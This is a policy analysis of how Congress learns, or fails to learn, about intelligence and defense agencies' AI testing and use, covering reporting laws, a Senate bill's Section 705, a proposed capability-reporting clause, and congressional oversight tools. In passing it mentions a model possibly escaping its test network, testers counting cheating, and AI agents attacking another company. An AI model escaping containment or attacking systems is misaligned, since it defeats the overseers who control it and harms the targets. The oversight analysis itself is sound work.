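In Case A, none of these laws would require a report to Congress while the NSA was only testing the unreleased commercial model. The public inventories exclude the NSA's classified systems. The registry covers an intelligence agency's own models, and the NSA could say it had only borrowed this one.

That would change if Cyber Command wanted to use the model as a weapon. General Rudd runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, so he would already know the test result. A legal review of the model would count towards the next quarterly notice to the defense committees, and the committees would receive another notice within 48 hours after Cyber Command first used the model as a weapon. Neither notice would go to the intelligence committees or have to include the NSA's test score.

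In Case B, where a model ranks intercepted messages, the agency should enter the model in the registry if Haines's directive is still in force and the Chief AI Officer has designated a registry. It should also list the ranking in its inventory if a restriction applies. The Chief AI Officer could ask for the inventory. Congress would receive no automatic report, but the intelligence committees could ask for the registry entry and the agency's latest evaluation of the model. Since December 2025 the agency head has had to track the model's performance, so it would be harder for the agency to claim it has no such records. The Senate Intelligence Committee's pending bill would require reports on some uses like this without a request.

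Case D, in which White House staff use a model to predict votes in Congress, might appear in a public inventory, because the federal law on information policy counts the Executive Office of the President as an agency. But in 1980 the Supreme Court held that the President's immediate staff are not part of an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, and White House lawyers could make the same argument about an inventory. If they lost, the entry would probably appear in the next annual inventory, after many of the votes, and might describe the use only as drafting and analysis.

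### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and these reporting duties covered almost none of the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traces the dispute to contracts of up to $200 million each that the Pentagon awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic said that national security agencies used its model Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon has not publicly described the full range of uses.

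Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials worried that the company might try to block uses it disliked. The Pentagon asked Anthropic and the other companies to permit "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic filed two court challenges on 9 March. A district court granted it a preliminary injunction, but the Congressional Research Service concluded that an appeals court had undone the injunction on 8 April by denying the company a stay.

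Congress could follow the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic through the press, the company's statements and the court cases. Officials may also have briefed some committees in private, but the laws on autonomous weapons gave them no obvious reason to report. The Pentagon's demand for a contract term did not change Directive 3000.09, and the company's refusal was not a waiver. The annual report on autonomous weapons probably would not have mentioned Claude either, because there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put any frontier model in such a weapon.

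One reported use of Claude probably fell under a notification law. Press reports indicated that the military had used the model in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. If the Pentagon treated this as a military operation under title 10, section 130f would have required written notice to the defense committees within 48 hours. But the section does not require the notice to identify the software used, so the committees could have received a prompt and accurate account of the raid without learning that Claude was used in it.

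Domestic surveillance was even less likely to produce a report. None of the duties in the table covers a plan to analyze Americans' data with a commercial model on a classified system. If an intelligence agency had made such a plan, the general duty to inform the intelligence committees could have applied. But the Pentagon could say it was only keeping its options open and had no activity to report.

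The argument over weapons was largely about capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might become critical to national defense, but said that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." To judge whether he was right, legislators would have needed error rates from realistic tests, but no law required the Pentagon or Anthropic to give Congress that data. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of April, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability.

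In his June memorandum, Trump made part of the Pentagon's position general policy. National security agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can allow exceptions for up to a year but must report each one in writing to the President's science and national security advisers within 30 days. Congress could require agency heads to send the same reports to the defense and intelligence committees.

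## The proposed duty to report novel AI uses before deployment

No AI law in force requires intelligence agencies to report regularly to Congress on how they plan to use AI. Section 705 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require the Director of National Intelligence to tell the intelligence committees twice a year which "novel" uses of AI the agencies are considering. The committees would get earlier warning than they do now, but agencies could comply for years without reporting how capable their models are.

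### Where the bill stands

The Senate Intelligence Committee sent the bill, S. 4615, to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. It was still on the Senate's calendar when the committee published its explanatory report on 5 August, and it does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December.

Its House counterpart, H.R. 9624, dates from 9 July. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved it on 20 July and published a summary, which mentions no equivalent of Section 705. According to the summary, the bill would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions, create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, and expand the role of the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. It would also strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats and safety, though the summary does not identify the recipients.

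The House committee was more demanding about money. Agencies would have to give Congress the "full, complete, and accurate cost" of each intelligence program, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). A sudden rise in one program's costs could be the committees' first sign that an agency had bought a powerful model.

Negotiators may drop Section 705 because only one chamber has proposed it. Federal News Network notes that the final law left out the House's 2025 reforms to open-source intelligence, which draws on public and commercial information.

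The 2026 intelligence bill became law as part of the annual defense act, and the 2027 bill could do the same. House and Senate negotiators are working on the defense bill in conference, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* In early December, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that party leaders might combine it with a government funding bill. The current funding law expires on 11 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add controls on chip exports. These accounts do not show whether Section 705 is part of the negotiations.

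Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the new committees could reintroduce Section 705 unchanged or with fixes.

### What the Director would have to report

Under Section 705, a use of AI is novel if the AI capability has not previously appeared in an intelligence agency's use-case inventory, if the use would violate a restriction in such an inventory, or if executive branch policy defines the use as "high-impact".

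The first report would be due 90 days after the bill became law, with another every 180 days until the section expired on 1 October 2032. If the President signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the committees would receive 12 reports. Each would cover novel uses that any intelligence agency was considering for the following year, and would have to describe:

1. the hardware and software the use requires;
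2. what the agency would do with the technology;
3. the risks and advantages the agency expects;
4. any measures to reduce those risks;
5. any testing the agency has done for this use;
6. any testing it still needs, and whether it has the resources;
7. any expected increase in costs.

The fifth and sixth items would be the most useful to a committee. If an agency planned to start using a model in March with six months of tests still to run, the committee could ask why it wasn't waiting for them to finish. But the Director would only have to describe the testing, not report its results, so an agency could mention a two-week evaluation without giving any scores. It might also list "a commercial language model" as its software without naming the model.

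Section 705 would require an agency to report a novel use of AI that it was only "considering", which could let the committees object before the agency had spent much money. Unlike the general duty to inform the committees, it would apply to anything an intelligence agency wants to do with AI, whether or not the work is an "intelligence activity", so the narrower definition of intelligence in Section 609 would not affect it.

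The reports would go only to the intelligence committees and would always be classified. The same bill requires an unclassified report, with an optional classified annex, on the use of AI in lethal targeting. Oddly, the public could read something about how AI helps choose targets but nothing about, say, a new translation tool.

### Whether a stronger model is "novel"

Suppose an agency's inventory includes "summarizing foreign news", and the agency replaces the model it uses for this with a much stronger one that can also write its own software and search millions of documents for patterns. Whether the agency must report the replacement depends on the meaning of "capability", which Section 705 does not define. Elsewhere in the bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee defined an AI model as "a capability or series of capabilities combined" that can produce predictions, recommendations or decisions.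 If "capability" means the same thing in Section 705, a new model is a new capability, and the agency should report it.

The agency could reply that the inventory is a list of uses, that summarizing foreign news is already on it, and that Congress did not ask for a report on every software upgrade. Most agencies would probably read the section this way, because it fits the idea of a use-case inventory and means less work. They could then avoid many reports by describing their uses broadly, for example as "language models for analysis". An agency might even argue that a capability in another agency's inventory is no longer novel, because the definition refers to "an" intelligence agency's inventory.

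The duty also depends on inventories that agencies may not have to keep. The law that Section 705 cites for the inventories does not require them, and the 2025 directive that does require them covers only restricted uses and may no longer be in force. An agency without an inventory would arguably have to report all its plans for AI, since none of its uses would have appeared in one before. It could end that obligation by writing an inventory, which it would not have to send to Congress.

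A notification duty on CIA spending also depends on what is novel. Last December's defense act (U.S. Congress, 2025) includes a section on guidance for deciding which expenditures are "novel and significant". Similar guidance for Section 705 could settle whether a model upgrade counts as novel.

### Who defines "high-impact"

An upgrade that failed the first test could still be reportable under the third, as a high-impact use. But the executive branch defines that term and can narrow it without going to Congress. Trump has already rescinded the Biden-era framework that identified high-impact uses in national security. If the new policy he ordered for national security systems listed only a few such uses, the third test would cover only those. If it listed none, the committees could cite the definition that civilian agencies use, but intelligence officials would probably answer that it was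 not written for them.

Section 705 does not require the executive to tell the committees when it changes the definition. Congress could add that requirement, modeled on the Pentagon's duty to report changes to its autonomous weapons directive within 30 days. Congress could also write its own definition into the law, which would be harder for the executive to weaken but slower for Congress to update.

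The second test has a similar problem, because the agency might be able to lift a restriction before starting a new use that would have violated it.

### What can happen in 180 days

Some uses could be left out of the reports because of timing alone. An agency might think of a new use a month after one report, begin it two months later, and enter it in the inventory. By the next report, the use would already have started, so the agency would no longer be considering it. The committees might never hear about it, even if it was high-impact. This gap is presumably unintended, because the Senate Intelligence Committee's August explanation described the section as giving it details "in advance of that technology's deployment".

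The gap matters because AI develops quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the field, found that the median time between changes in the leading model was about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change three or four times between reports and about seven times during the year that each report covers.

Many of those changes would be too small to interest Congress, but a gain like Astra's over GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC Prize puzzles would be large enough. Agencies may take longer than companies to adopt a new model, but Trump has told the national security agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models.

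A quick notice when something important changes would work better than a report every seven weeks, which would mostly repeat the previous one. The Senate Intelligence Committee used short deadlines elsewhere in the bill. The Director would have 48 hours to report a decision to restrict intelligence support for Israel, Ukraine or Taiwan. Another section would ban certain models that have generated child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, and an agency head who waived that ban would have seven days to notify the committees.

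### The four cases under Section 705

In Case A, the NSA could say that it was testing the unreleased model, not employing it, and so had nothing to report. Even if the committees disagreed, a 30-day test could begin and end between two reports. If the NSA planned to use the model later, the report should mention the test, but perhaps not the finding.

Section 705 would work best in Case B, where an agency wants a model to rank intercepted messages. If the inventory had no similar entry, the agency would have to report its plan, along with the risks and any tests still needed. The committees could then ask for the model's error rate before its rankings determined which messages analysts read. But if the agency already listed older software for sorting messages, it could call the model an upgrade and not report it.

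Section 705 has no exception for covert action, so in Case C the committees could learn from the report that a model was running the influence operation, even though the President's finding need not mention the model. If the President had limited access to that finding to eight congressional leaders, he would probably object to describing the operation in a report to both full committees. The CIA could perhaps describe the technology without naming the country. Once the agency had entered the capability in its inventory, it could argue that a second campaign elsewhere was not novel.

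Section 705 does not cover the White House staff in Case D, who use a model to plan votes in Congress, because they are outside the intelligence community. If the NSA ran the model for them, the committees could argue that the NSA was employing it. The section also does not cover Cyber Command or the military's combatant commands, but it does cover the armed services' intelligence branches. An Army intelligence unit might therefore have to report a model that a combatant command could use without reporting it under this section.

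### The bill's other AI provisions

Several neighboring sections would produce information about the models agencies use, but Congress would not receive all of it.

| Section | Subject | What the intelligence committees would receive |
|---|---|---|
| 702 | AI in lethal targeting | One report within 180 days |
| 703 | Testing methods, security incidents and AI agents | No report |
| 705 | Novel uses of AI | A report after 90 days, then every 180 days |
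| 710 | Flaws in AI systems, and flaws that AI finds | One report and one briefing within 90 days |

Under Section 702 (unrelated to the surveillance law of the same number), the Director would review how intelligence agencies use AI to support lethal targeting. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, would study how frontier models could introduce bias or errors and where in the process people could catch them. The Director's report would have to identify the AI tools that agencies use, what each does, how much autonomy it has, and whether a person must review its output before it circulates. It would also have to explain whether agencies tell users about a tool's limits, such as when its training data ends.

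This reporting requirement is more specific than anything in Section 705, and it would give the committees a list of tools to ask about. But the Director would report only once and would not have to provide error rates. A related section would require agencies to label AI output with the model's name if the output could inform lethal targeting. An officer who saw the same name on two reports would know that they were not independent judgments. The labels would have to remain visible on intelligence systems, but the section would not require the military to keep them when the information moves to military systems.

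Section 703 would require a process for tracking incidents that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems. A foreign spy stealing or tampering with a model would clearly count, but a model escaping its test network might not, since the model's own security could be intact. As reported, the section does not require anyone to tell Congress about any incident, so the committees would have to ask for the records.

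Under the same section, AI officers would review each agency's testing methods and benchmarks and make sure they kept pace with the systems being tested. Their findings would help a committee judge a test score, but the section does not require the officers to share those findings with the committee either. Much of this work would fall to the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer. Federal law does not establish that position, and Federal News Network reported in July that it was unclear whether anyone held it. The House bill would write the position into law, so the two bills would work better together.

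Section 703 also covers AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions themselves. The Director would have up to a year to review how agents gain access to intelligence, and until then could not let outside agencies use intelligence in their own agents. This restriction would not stop the White House model in Case D, because it exempts systems that only give a person information or advice.

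Section 710 concerns the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for their own use. The NSA's director would assess whether the process can handle flaws in AI systems, such as ways to steal a model or defeat its safeguards. The director would also brief the intelligence committees on how many flaws AI systems had found in other software, and whether outside hackers using AI could find the same flaws so quickly that keeping them secret was no longer worthwhile.

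That briefing could be the committees' best indirect measure of capability, because a steep rise in the number of flaws would suggest that the models had improved. The measure would be rough, because the number would also rise if agencies ran more searches, and the NSA would not have to give separate figures for each model.

Section 616 would also remove reporting, briefing and related requirements from 18 existing provisions that the Senate Intelligence Committee considers "unnecessary, outdated, or duplicative". Most, such as those on Chinese mineral investments and foreign influence in universities, have little to do with AI. But one concerns exemptions from cybersecurity rules for national security systems. Removing that requirement could matter if an agency exempted a network that ran a frontier model. The committee should check that it would still learn of such an exemption some other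 way.

### What a duty to report capabilities would need

Section 705 bases reporting on what an agency plans to do, whereas a duty to report capabilities would apply to what a test has found, even if the agency had no plans for the model.

The duty to report could apply when a model meets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model, but that threshold covers only cyber capabilities, and the NSA could raise it. The duty could also apply when a model at least doubles the success rate, or halves the failure rate, that the agency last reported for the same tasks. A rise from 5% to 10% would then count, as would a rise from 90% to 95%. Requiring a fixed rise of 20 percentage points would not work, because a model that already succeeds 90% of the time cannot improve by that much.

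The comparison should be with the last reported result, not the last test. If three models in a row scored 10%, 14% and 20%, none would double the score of the one before it, but the third would double the score of the first. The rule would also need to allow for chance, since in 50 attempts one more success is enough to raise a score from 2% to 4%.

If only test results triggered a report, agencies could avoid reporting by not testing. The duty should therefore also apply when an agency starts using a government-held model without a recent test of the version its staff will use.

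The law should name the Armed Services and Appropriations committees as recipients along with the intelligence committees, since they oversee much of the same work. It should also give every member of those committees access to the reports, so that officials could not brief only the chairs. Each report would have to describe the test conditions so that the committees could compare scores.

Large jumps need a separate, faster notice. In Case A, a full report after 30 days might arrive after the NSA had returned the model. A one-page notice within seven days would usually leave the committees some time to ask for a further test.

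Someone other than the testers should check a sample of the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could do this with outside technical help, but the law would have to guarantee it access to intelligence agencies' records. Developers could spot some mistakes, but they have an interest in the result. Congress also can't question them as discreetly as before. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that in November Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their government work and to coordinate with it.

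When a committee receives no report, it cannot tell whether the agency has found nothing or has decided not to report. The law should therefore also require agency heads to certify regularly that they have reported everything it requires. Enforcement could follow the existing rule on controlled access programs, which bars spending until Congress has received notice. For AI, the spending limit should apply to using models but not to testing them, because blocking tests would reduce what agencies and Congress know about the models.

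### An illustrative clause

The following text is illustrative and does not come from any bill.

The proposed law would require the head of each federal agency, and of each office in the Executive Office of the President, to report to Congress in three cases: when that body finds that a government-held model passes the threshold for a covered frontier model; when it finds that a government-held model has at least doubled the success rate, or halved the failure rate, last reported for the same tasks and conditions, by more than chance would explain; and when it starts to use a government-held model without having tested that version, as its staff will use it, in the previous 180 days. Written notice would be due within 7 days and a full report within 30, and each body would have to report its best existing results within 90 days after enactment. Reports would go to the intelligence, Armed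 Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, where every member, and cleared staff whom the committees designate, could read them. Each report would have to identify the model and version, the tasks, scores and number of attempts, the tools and human help available, the safeguards in place, how the testers counted cheating, and any change in method or threshold. The Government Accountability Office would repeat or observe a sample of tests each year, and agencies would have to give it the access it needs. Every 180 days, the head of each body would have to certify that it had made every report due. If a report or certificate were 30 days late, the body could not spend money on using government-held models, except for testing, until it complied. The President could suspend this limit for 30 days to counter an attack in progress, with written notice to the same committees. Agencies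 could put software flaws, targets and intelligence sources in an annex with narrower access, and developers would keep all trade-secret protection for information in a report.

In Case A, the committees would receive a notice within seven days of the finding. In Case D, the White House would have to report its model's test results if they met a trigger, or disclose that it had started using the model without testing it. It would not have to reveal what staff had asked the model to do.

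The clause would be less useful in Case C, because the committees might learn how persuasive a model was without learning that the CIA was using it to run invented personas. Congress would still need to require agencies to report uses, and could keep Section 705 for that purpose after closing the gap between reports.

### Objections to the clause

Agencies would complain about the burden, and Congress should take the complaint seriously because it often requests reports and then forgets them, as the long list in Section 616 suggests. If every new leading model met a trigger, an agency that tested them all would send about seven reports a year. Much of the information should already exist, because agency heads have had to track the performance of their AI since December 2025. Requiring tests before use would add costs, especially for small offices, but an office that cannot afford to test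 a model has little basis for relying on it in secret work. Congress could also add an expiry date, as the Senate committee did in Section 705.

A second worry is leaks. A file of what each government model could do would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and the clause would send it to six committees. Section 705 carries some of the same risk because it would put every agency's plans into one report. Separating scores from software flaws would reduce the damage from a leak, and committee staff could keep the reports in secure rooms. If the risk still seemed too high, Congress could drop the Appropriations committees from the list, but then the people who approve the money would not receive the reports.

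Developers would worry about their trade secrets. They give the NSA unreleased models voluntarily, and some might stop if their test results went to Congress. The committee has already drafted one protection in Section 701, which would set up a program for sharing threat information with AI companies, exempt what the companies provide from public disclosure, and preserve their trade-secret rights. Anthropic and OpenAI have briefed congressional staff on their own models, so some developers are comfortable telling Congress a good deal. But a company might not want legislators to see a poor safety result just before a launch. If enough companies withdrew, Congress would have to choose between weaker reporting and mandatory testing.

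The President might argue that the Constitution lets him control national security secrets and keep his staff's advice confidential. Past presidents have claimed the power to delay notice of covert actions, and this President could sign the clause into law while reserving the right to ignore parts of it. His argument would be strongest for models used in the White House, but the clause covers only what a model can do and how it was tested, not the questions staff ask or the answers they receive. It would be harder to call the NSA's test scores presidential advice, and Congress has already made spending on other secret programs depend on notice. Opponents could also object that the spending limit might take a useful model away from soldiers or analysts because an official missed a deadline. The 30-day grace period should prevent that in most cases, and Congress could exempt uses that protect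 lives in immediate danger.

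## What Congress can do when the executive withholds information

Since August 2026, the White House has refused to publish its written framework for testing AI companies' unreleased models under Executive Order 14409. Senators have asked about it and a nonprofit has sued for it, so far without success. Congress has stronger tools than letters, but most are slow, and several depend on officials who work for the President.

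### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies reviewed the framework with the White House. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to release it, so only companies that might take part would know the details. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* added that the administration had not said who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

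The day before that meeting, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats sent nine questions to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials. Their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), was partly a response to the Commerce Department's June order that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days before the department lifted the order.

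The senators asked what standards the administration used to restrict a model, which laws it relied on, and which officials made the decisions. They also asked whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

In their nine questions, the senators did not ask for any test results or the text of the framework. They also did not write to the director of the NSA, who decides whether a model passes the threshold. They might therefore have learned little about what any model could do, even from a complete answer.

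The 30 days ended in early September, and no reply appears to be public. That month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not responded to repeated requests for comment. Neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive."

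On 6 October Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that two Democratic senators had written to administration officials to ask how much influence the industry had had on the framework. A month later Susie Wiles, who had received the August letter as White House chief of staff, lost that job to Stephen Miller, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn’t Like Stephen Miller?*

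### The lawsuit for the records

A nonprofit's lawsuit has produced the fullest official description of the framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

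On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records, which the government had to provide:

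| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal advice and privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Internal advice and privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may have early access | 46 pages | National security, the same statute, confidential business information |

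The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase does not exactly match the definition of any of the three classification levels, so it is unclear how secret the framework is. Yet the government had reviewed the framework with several companies and sent them the messages about trusted partners. The companies' employees may have signed nondisclosure agreements, but the government was evidently willing to let outsiders read these documents.

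The government cited the draft order as the record that covered the framework's legal basis, and the order reportedly included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. The senators had asked about legal authority in August. If the administration gives them the same answer it gave Protect Democracy, they will not see the legal reasoning, even though the administration did not withhold the draft order on national security grounds.

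### What Congress may already have seen

The October refusal applied to the public, but the Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department reads this provision as covering requests from committees and chambers, but not from individual members. A committee could therefore ask for all 30 records, and the exemptions claimed against Protect Democracy would not by themselves justify a refusal, though the executive could still assert privilege.

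It is not publicly known whether the intelligence committees have read the framework. Officials may have shown it to them in a secure room, and members who had seen it could not discuss the classified parts. Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, three of the five senators who signed the August letter, sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Their signatures suggest that private channels had not satisfied them by then, but the senators may also have wanted answers they could use in public.

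Members outside those committees have also lost a public source of information. The Commerce Department's AI testing center abruptly stopped publishing its safety reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why, according to an Associated Press story that N+ published in Spanish as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Two former officials said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

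### What the Supreme Court decided in Egan

Executive officials who withhold secrets from Congress often rely on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Thomas Egan had lost his job as a laborer at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Court ruled 5 to 3 that a federal personnel board could not review the reasons for the denial. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the President's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant."

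*Egan* was a dispute between an employee and the Navy, and the Court did not consider what Congress may see. It found that the President can control secrets without a statute, but did not decide whether he can defy one. Blackmun also wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude on national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress has some power to set the rules.

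The Supreme Court has never decided whether a President may keep classified information from a committee that has a statutory right to it. It had a chance to do so in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989). Congress had barred agencies from spending money to enforce certain secrecy agreements that could stop employees from talking to legislators, and a district judge, relying partly on *Egan*, had held that this interfered with the President's powers. The Court vacated that ruling and told the judge to avoid the constitutional question if possible.

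The Office of Legal Counsel has read the President's power more broadly than the Court has. In 1986, after the Reagan administration had sold arms to Iran without telling Congress, the office concluded that a duty to give "timely" notice left the President "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to give it. In 1996 it advised that Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to disclose classified information to legislators without authorization. Neither opinion binds Congress or the courts.

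Congress has its own constitutional arguments for obtaining the information. It cannot write sensible laws about AI testing without knowing how the tests work, and in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court held that the power to investigate is an essential part of the power to legislate. The Constitution also forbids the executive from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress's case is strongest for test results that the government has already shared with a developer.

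### Letters

Any member of Congress can write to the executive branch, but the executive branch doesn't have to answer. In 2017 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that individual members, including the senior minority members of committees, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee delegates it. On that view, the administration could treat the August letter as an ordinary inquiry, even though the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had signed it.

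In October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, sent Trump a letter on a subject close to Case D, in which White House staff use a model for policy and votes. They asked for a closed briefing by 11 November on his own use of AI chatbots, including the contracts, security safeguards and record retention. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* quotes their reason, which was that press reports said Trump had "spent hours" with xAI's Grok in December 2025 and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. They argued that the prompts and answers are presidential records, which the law requires the White House to preserve.

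Letters to companies can get a quicker response. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chairman, opened an investigation into OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI answered the same day by pointing to a detailed report it had already published, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. An OpenAI report could help explain Case A, but it would not contain the NSA's findings.

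Federal law gives minority members of two committees a stronger tool than an ordinary letter. Any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, can request information from an agency on matters within their committee's jurisdiction, and the statute requires the agency to provide it. Administrations of both parties have disputed whether members can enforce this requirement in court. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on the question but never decided it.

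### Holds on nominees

A senator can put a hold on a nominee by giving notice that they will object to a quick vote. The Senate majority can get around the hold by using floor time, so the tactic works best when the majority is busy and the administration wants the nominee in place soon.

Senator Ron Wyden used a hold to get information about the NSA in 2023. He had learned that the agency was buying Americans' internet records from data brokers, but could not say so publicly. In November he placed a hold on Timothy Haugh's nomination to lead the NSA until the agency disclosed whether it bought such records. In December the agency's outgoing director acknowledged in an unclassified letter that it did, and the Senate confirmed Haugh that month. A senator could use a hold in the same way to ask how many unreleased AI models the NSA has tested.

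Wyden already knew what to ask for, and the answer was short enough to declassify in a letter. A hold would be less useful for discovering a program the senator had never heard of. Holds are also weaker when the Senate confirms nominees in groups, as its majority began doing for many lower-level posts in 2025.

The Senate's pending intelligence bill would reduce the number of nominees available for this purpose. In his minority views, printed by the Senate Intelligence Committee, Wyden objected that four intelligence posts would no longer need Senate confirmation. Two are the general counsels of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. These may be the most important of the four for AI, because the general counsels advise on whether existing law allows a new use of a model. Without confirmation hearings, senators would lose the chance to ask future general counsels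 under oath how they read those laws.

### Conditions on funds

Congress can make a program's funding conditional on a report. In February 2003 it gave the Pentagon 90 days to report on Total Information Awareness, a research project to search large databases for signs of terrorism, or lose the project's funding. The Pentagon delivered the report on time, whereas a letter requesting the same information might have gone unanswered for months.

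That September, Congress ended most of the project's funding, but a classified annex allowed some of its tools to continue for foreign intelligence. Journalists later reported that parts of the work had moved to an office at NSA headquarters. A legislator who read only the public law could have believed the whole project had stopped.

A funding condition on AI testing would need to define precisely what it covered. If Congress barred spending on "evaluations of covered frontier models" until the NSA reported, the agency could call the same work network defense or research. The committees could put a narrower definition in the classified annex, but fewer members could then check it.

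The Senate Intelligence Committee is willing to propose spending bans in other areas. Its report on the pending bill would bar the National Counterterrorism Center from spending money on analysis of terrorist threats with no foreign connection, with an exception for attacks of unknown origin. The President can veto a new condition, so Congress usually attaches one to a bill he needs, such as the annual defense act. A dispute over the condition can then delay pay and equipment that have nothing to do with AI.

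### Subpoenas and contempt

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. The chairs of many House committees can issue one alone, while Senate committees usually need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. A subpoena can cover classified documents, and the committee can offer to receive them in its secure rooms, which removes one of the executive's practical objections.

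In September 2019 the House Intelligence Committee subpoenaed Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, for a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Maguire had withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. The committee received the complaint 12 days later, but by then the dispute was public and the Speaker had announced an impeachment inquiry. The subpoena might well have had less effect without that pressure.

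If an official refuses to comply, a chamber can vote to hold the official in contempt. In 1975, a House committee led by Representative Otis Pike voted to cite Secretary of State Henry Kissinger for contempt over classified State Department proposals for covert actions, which President Ford had withheld. Pike dropped the matter before the full House voted, after the White House gave the committee the substance of the papers.

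Contempt of Congress is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Since 1984 the department has maintained that it will not prosecute an official who withheld documents because the President claimed executive privilege. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges, so an official who defies a subpoena in 2027 might have to consider who will run the department after January 2029. Each chamber can also arrest people on its own authority, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

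### Going to court

A committee can instead ask a court to enforce its subpoena. The House has done this several times, but the process is usually slow. In 2019 it subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, who testified more than two years later, after a settlement. The Senate has a statute for enforcing subpoenas in court, but it exempts executive officials who assert a governmental privilege rather than a purely personal one. A Senate committee that wanted the testing framework would therefore find it harder to sue than a House committee would.

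The best precedent for AI may be a case about records held by a company. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had requested its help with national security wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected claims to absolute power from both the House and the executive branch and told them to negotiate. It later proposed that the subcommittee check a sample of the FBI's underlying memoranda, and the two sides eventually settled.

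In the same way, a House committee could subpoena an AI developer for its copy of the testing framework or the NSA's feedback on an unreleased model. If the administration sued to stop the company from complying, the court would probably again prefer a compromise, such as letting a few members read the documents without keeping copies. Reaching one could still take a year or more.

### The CIA interrogation inquiry

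The Senate Intelligence Committee tested several of these limits when it investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001. The committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to begin the investigation. Under an agreement with the CIA, committee staff worked in an agency building in Virginia and read more than six million pages on a computer network the CIA had set up. The agency had promised that its employees would stay out of the staff's part of the network.

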